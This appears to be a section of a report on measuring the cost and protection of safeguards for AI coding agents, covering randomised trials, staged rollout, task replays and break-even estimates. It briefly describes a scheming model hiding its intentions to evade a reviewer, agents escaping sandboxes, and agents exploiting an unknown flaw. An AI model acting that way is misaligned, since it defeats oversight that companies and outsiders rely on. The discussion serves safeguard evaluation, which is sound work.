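If a company compares the month before a safeguard with the month after, and a new model arrives in between, it may mistake the model's effect for the safeguard's. Random assignment avoids this because the groups with and without the safeguard both get the new model. OpenAI can already vary Codex settings by team, so it could give a safeguard to a random half of its teams without building much. Developers in METR's trials didn't want to work without AI. Fewer people should object to a safeguard trial, since everyone keeps an agent.

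The main difficulty is sample size. Take a company with 1,000 staff in 50 teams of 20, where output per person has a standard deviation of half the average. People on the same team work on similar things, so their output tends to rise and fall together. The usual correction divides the number of people by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the size of a team and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between teams. If ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 staff count as only about 345 independent people. The trial could then reliably detect a change in output of about 15%. To detect a loss of 0.5%, the company would need roughly 900 times as many staff. METR also expects less statistical power if it assigns whole developers instead of single tasks.

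Comparing each team with its own earlier output would reduce the noise, but not nearly enough to detect small losses. So the company has to measure those losses directly, by recording the time staff spend on prompts, access requests and refusals. The trial is still worth running, because it could reveal a large loss that those records miss.

Teams also influence one another. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft engineers who had just gained access to a new coding agent. When more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager were using it, an engineer had about three times the odds of trying it as an engineer with no such colleagues using it. The study is observational and concerns a tool, but workarounds could plausibly spread the same way. An engineer whose team has the safeguard may copy settings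 from a friend whose team doesn't, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should.

A company can reduce this spillover by randomising whole departments, but then it has fewer units to compare. With ten departments of 100 people and the same ρ, the 1,000 staff would provide about as much information as 92 people randomised individually.

Accidents can also hit teams whose agents didn't cause them. Suppose agents in the unprotected teams cause ten accidents and agents in the protected teams cause two, all on a shared cluster where each accident is equally likely to hit either group. Each group then suffers about six. A company that counted accidents by victim would conclude that the safeguard did nothing, so it should count them by the team whose agent caused them.

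Some staff will avoid the safeguard during the trial. If the company drops them from the analysis, it will keep mostly the people whom the safeguard bothered least, and so underestimate the friction. It should compare everyone assigned to the safeguard, including those who switched it off, with everyone not assigned to it. This comparison measures the effect of introducing the safeguard, which is what the company is deciding whether to do. Staff may also behave differently if they know what the trial records. For example, if they know the company is timing their answers to prompts, they may answer faster and read less.

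### Introducing it in stages

If a security team believes in a safeguard and doesn't want to withhold it from half the company, it can give the safeguard to a few more teams each month, in random order, until everyone has it. Each month, the company compares teams that have the safeguard with teams still waiting for it. Agent use changes too fast for comparisons between different months to be reliable.

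Staged introduction also shows how a safeguard's effects change as people get used to it. Friction is probably worst in the first weeks, while staff are still learning how to word requests and administrators are still fixing bad rules. Protection may also decline over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes, as a hypothesis for later studies to test, that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. A two-week trial could therefore overstate both the friction and the protection.

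If a safeguard's effect on output changes over time, a company can misestimate the loss when teams adopt it at different times. Suppose each team loses 4% of its output in its first month with a safeguard and 1% in every later month. Team A starts in January and team B in February. Between those months, B's output falls by four percentage points while A's recovers by three. If the company uses A as the comparison for B, it estimates a loss of seven points when the true loss is four. Only teams that haven't started yet make a fair comparison, and none remain once every team has the safeguard.

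Another change may arrive during the trial. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their study just before Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose access to one of the company's two coding agents, because engineers forced to switch would have looked like willing adopters of the other one. An 11-day pause on frontier models would disrupt a trial at an AI company at least as much.

Before any team starts using the safeguard, the company can run it in shadow mode, where it records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. This is an easy way to find false blocks, but it doesn't show what an agent would do after a refusal, or how many engineers would write a rule to avoid one. *ZeroGate* (2026), which proposes a system for checking agents' actions, advises companies to report shadow results separately from enforced ones. It also recommends using the same mix of work before and after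 the change, and counting requests that never reached the reviewer. Otherwise, a safeguard that drops requests when it is busy would look faster than it is.

### Replaying recorded tasks

A company can also rerun tasks that agents have already done, with and without the safeguard. Using the same tasks for both removes much of the noise from the comparison, and the reruns don't interrupt anyone's work.

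Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, used this design on a public benchmark. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times each, under three levels of restriction. The strictest level allowed connections only to a fixed list of sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell for every agent, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. The agent whose success rate fell least had the largest rise in cost, so a company that tracked only finished tasks would have underestimated its loss.

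On one task, an agent's success rate stayed at about 84% over 100 runs at each level, but the median cost of a run nearly tripled, mostly because the agent had to build or find substitutes for things it could no longer download.

Most of the drop in success could be predicted from whether the benchmark's own standard solution still worked under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks where it did, the average success rate barely moved (from 73.8% to 71.8%). On 32 others, that solution failed but the policy allowed another, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before involving any agents, a company could therefore rerun its ordinary scripts under a new policy to see which work the policy is likely to disrupt.

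A company also needs to check the scoring. On the remaining seven tasks, the policy made success impossible. On two tasks, the scoring program wrongly failed agents that had built the right tool, because it looked for the tool in a folder the agents were no longer allowed to change.

Replays can also reveal friction that is easy to remove. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes how the coding-tool company Cursor ran its internal benchmark with and without a sandbox. Agents kept retrying blocked commands without asking for more permission. When Cursor changed the error messages to name the restriction that blocked the command, the agents recovered much better. Cursor then introduced the sandbox slowly. It reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often, but doesn't explain how it made that comparison.

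A replay doesn't involve staff, so it can't measure their attention, fatigue or workarounds. It also misses anything absent from the records, such as tasks that staff have stopped giving to agents. If the replayed actions have real consequences, the replay needs a copy of the systems involved, which is hard to arrange for a shared training cluster. Davidovich and colleagues measured only what the restrictions took away and did not test whether they improved security.

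### Has anyone randomised a safeguard?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their safeguards don't describe a randomised trial on their own staff. Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers didn't assign people to work under different safeguards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for supervising agents on employees of a large technology company. Each employee used both the old and new versions, with the order balanced across participants. With only 12 participants, the study could reliably detect only large differences.

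*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a trial much closer to what a company would need, though the 113 people in its analysis were members of the public who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action. Another reviewed only the actions that a model passed on to them. The third wrote four rules in advance, covering spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never".

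The people who wrote rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group asked to approve every action and 54% for the group with the model. Most of the rule writers had chosen "ask" and then said yes when the agent asked. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent writing them.

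Random assignment put too few people in the rules group, so Yan recruited more for that group alone, a flaw the paper discloses. The result was similar among the 94 people from the original random assignment. Nothing real was at stake in the simulation, so the exact rates don't carry over to engineers at an AI company. The trial still shows why a company shouldn't judge a safeguard by the number of prompts.

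### A break-even example

All the figures in this example are assumptions.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 |
| Working time per person | 1,800 hours a year |
| Time the safeguard takes | 0.5% (about 12 minutes a week) |
| Average loss from an agent accident | 45 hours of staff time |
| Share of accidents the safeguard prevents | 80% |

The safeguard takes nine hours a year from each person, or 9,000 hours in total, which is five staff-years. It pays for itself on ordinary accidents alone if it averts more than that. The break-even number of accidents is

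9,000 / (0.8 × 45) = 250 a year,

or one for every four employees. If agents would otherwise cause 400 accidents, these would waste ten staff-years. The safeguard averts eight of them and leaves the company three staff-years better off.

Accidents also waste computing time, which the company needs to convert into staff time. If 300 processors each lose a day of training, the company loses 7,200 processor-hours. At $3 per processor-hour and $300 per hour of staff time, that loss equals 72 staff hours.

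If 30% of staff avoid the safeguard, the staff time it takes falls to 3.5 staff-years, not counting time spent on workarounds. The effect on protection depends on which staff avoid it.

| | Staff-years lost to friction | Staff-years of accidents averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the safeguard | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 30% avoid it, and they are typical | 3.5 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 30% avoid it, and their agents cause half the accidents | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
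| 30% avoid it, and they account for half the accidents and half the friction | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

If the people who avoid the safeguard are typical, it is just as worthwhile for each remaining user, but the company benefits less overall. If the avoiders' agents cause more than about 56% of the accidents while the avoiders bear only a normal share of the friction, the safeguard's benefit no longer outweighs its friction. But the friction metrics would look better in both cases, because average time lost would fall from 0.5% to 0.35% or less.

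Averages also depend heavily on the largest accidents. Suppose one big accident a year, on average, accounts for half of the ten staff-years. In a year when it doesn't occur, the safeguard averts only four staff-years of losses and appears not to be worth the five it takes. A company that ran its trial in that year might drop a safeguard that saves more time than it takes over a decade.

### Why a measured average fails for catastrophes

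The problem is far worse for harm that has never happened. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 a year and the safeguard halves it, a year-long trial will almost certainly record no catastrophe in either group. A company would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe just to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below one in 1,000.

The company can still multiply its guesses for the probability and size of the harm. A safeguard that removes a 0.05% yearly chance of losing 10,000 staff-years averts an average loss of five staff-years a year, equal to the friction in the example. The safeguard would be worth ten times its friction if the harm were ten times larger, but only a tenth if the probability were ten times smaller. A trial can't narrow either guess, and staff-years are a strange unit for harm to people outside the company.

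A safeguard's success against ordinary accidents is a poor substitute for this evidence. Trębacz and colleagues warn against counting OpenAI's reviewer as protection against scheming, because a model that hides its intentions could make requests that look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't see it. A safeguard could prevent 80% of careless deletions and do almost nothing against such a model.

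### Cheapest risk reduction or a required level?

One response is to keep comparing safeguards anyway, as in the safety-usefulness model discussed earlier. Suppose a company can spare five staff-years. One large safeguard would use all five and cut the estimated risk by 20%, while three smaller ones would together use the same five and cut it by 35%. A rule requiring the large safeguard would leave the company less safe than the three smaller ones would. On this view, rough estimates are better than none, because the company makes a trade-off whether or not it estimates the effects.

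The alternative is to fix a level of protection and accept whatever friction comes with it. One argument for this is that a company under pressure has a strong incentive to estimate risk as low, and nobody can prove the estimate wrong until the harm happens. It is much easier to check whether an agent can reach the model weights than whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 0.01%.

Safeguards can also depend on one another. If an agent has two ways out of a sandbox, closing one might cut the risk by only 5%, because the agent would use the other, while closing both might cut it by 90%. A company that judged each measure separately could reject both. It could avoid this mistake by comparing combinations of safeguards, but only if it knew about both exits. OpenAI hadn't known about the flaw its agents used in July.

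Fixed levels also have problems. Someone still has to choose the level, which involves weighing safety against lost work, even if nobody does so explicitly. If the level is too high, staff may avoid the safeguard, or it may delay a careful company while a careless one catches up. A company can also meet a target such as "stops 90% of planted attacks" by getting better at stopping planted attacks without necessarily getting better at stopping real ones.

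When Anthropic published auto mode's 17% miss rate, it wrote that whether this is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against." It described auto mode as a big improvement for people who run agents with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. This comparison is a sensible way to choose between two settings for everyday work, but it doesn't establish whether missing one dangerous action in six is good enough for an agent that can reach a company's model weights.

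Auto mode mixes the two approaches. It never approves sending secrets outside the company, but most of its other decisions depend on whether the user agreed to the action. This seems right in principle. A company can measure the average damage and adjust its safeguards when damage is common and staff can repair it. A required level of protection is easier to defend when one failure could be irreversible and the estimates are mostly guesswork. The company can still measure friction to find the least burdensome way to meet that level.

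### Who should decide?

Careful, reasonable teams can misjudge a safeguard when they consider only its effects on themselves. In the break-even example, the safeguard prevents accidents that would take up eight staff-years. Suppose only two of those would have fallen on the teams whose agents caused the accidents, because most of the damage affects other users of a shared cluster. Those teams would lose five staff-years to the safeguard's friction and save two, so they would oppose it if they judged by their own work alone. The security team is accountable for the accidents but loses none of the five staff-years, so it might want a stricter safeguard than the company needs.

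Staff and security teams also know different things. Staff know the most about friction, including which tasks they have stopped trying, but their impressions are not a reliable measure of protection. In Yan's trial, all three groups of participants reported a similar sense of control, although one group let through many more unrequested actions. Security teams can test protection but may never hear about an experiment that someone quietly abandoned.

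Outsiders can also test protection, and a company can't easily tune its safeguard to tests it hasn't seen. Apollo Research kept one set of attacks hidden from Anthropic while Anthropic strengthened auto mode. Anthropic reports that the stronger version caught about half of the hidden attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Outsiders can't measure friction this way unless the company shares its records. They also have a claim to a say in how much protection is required, since they bear some of the risk.

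*ZeroGate* recommends that a company decide before a trial which groups may benefit and which must not end up worse off. These groups include people waiting for answers, background jobs, reviewers and the operators of the systems that agents act on. It also suggests agreeing in advance which failures would end the trial and who is responsible for undoing the change. For an AI company, the operators should include outside firms such as Hugging Face, which had no part in deciding how OpenAI restricted its agents.
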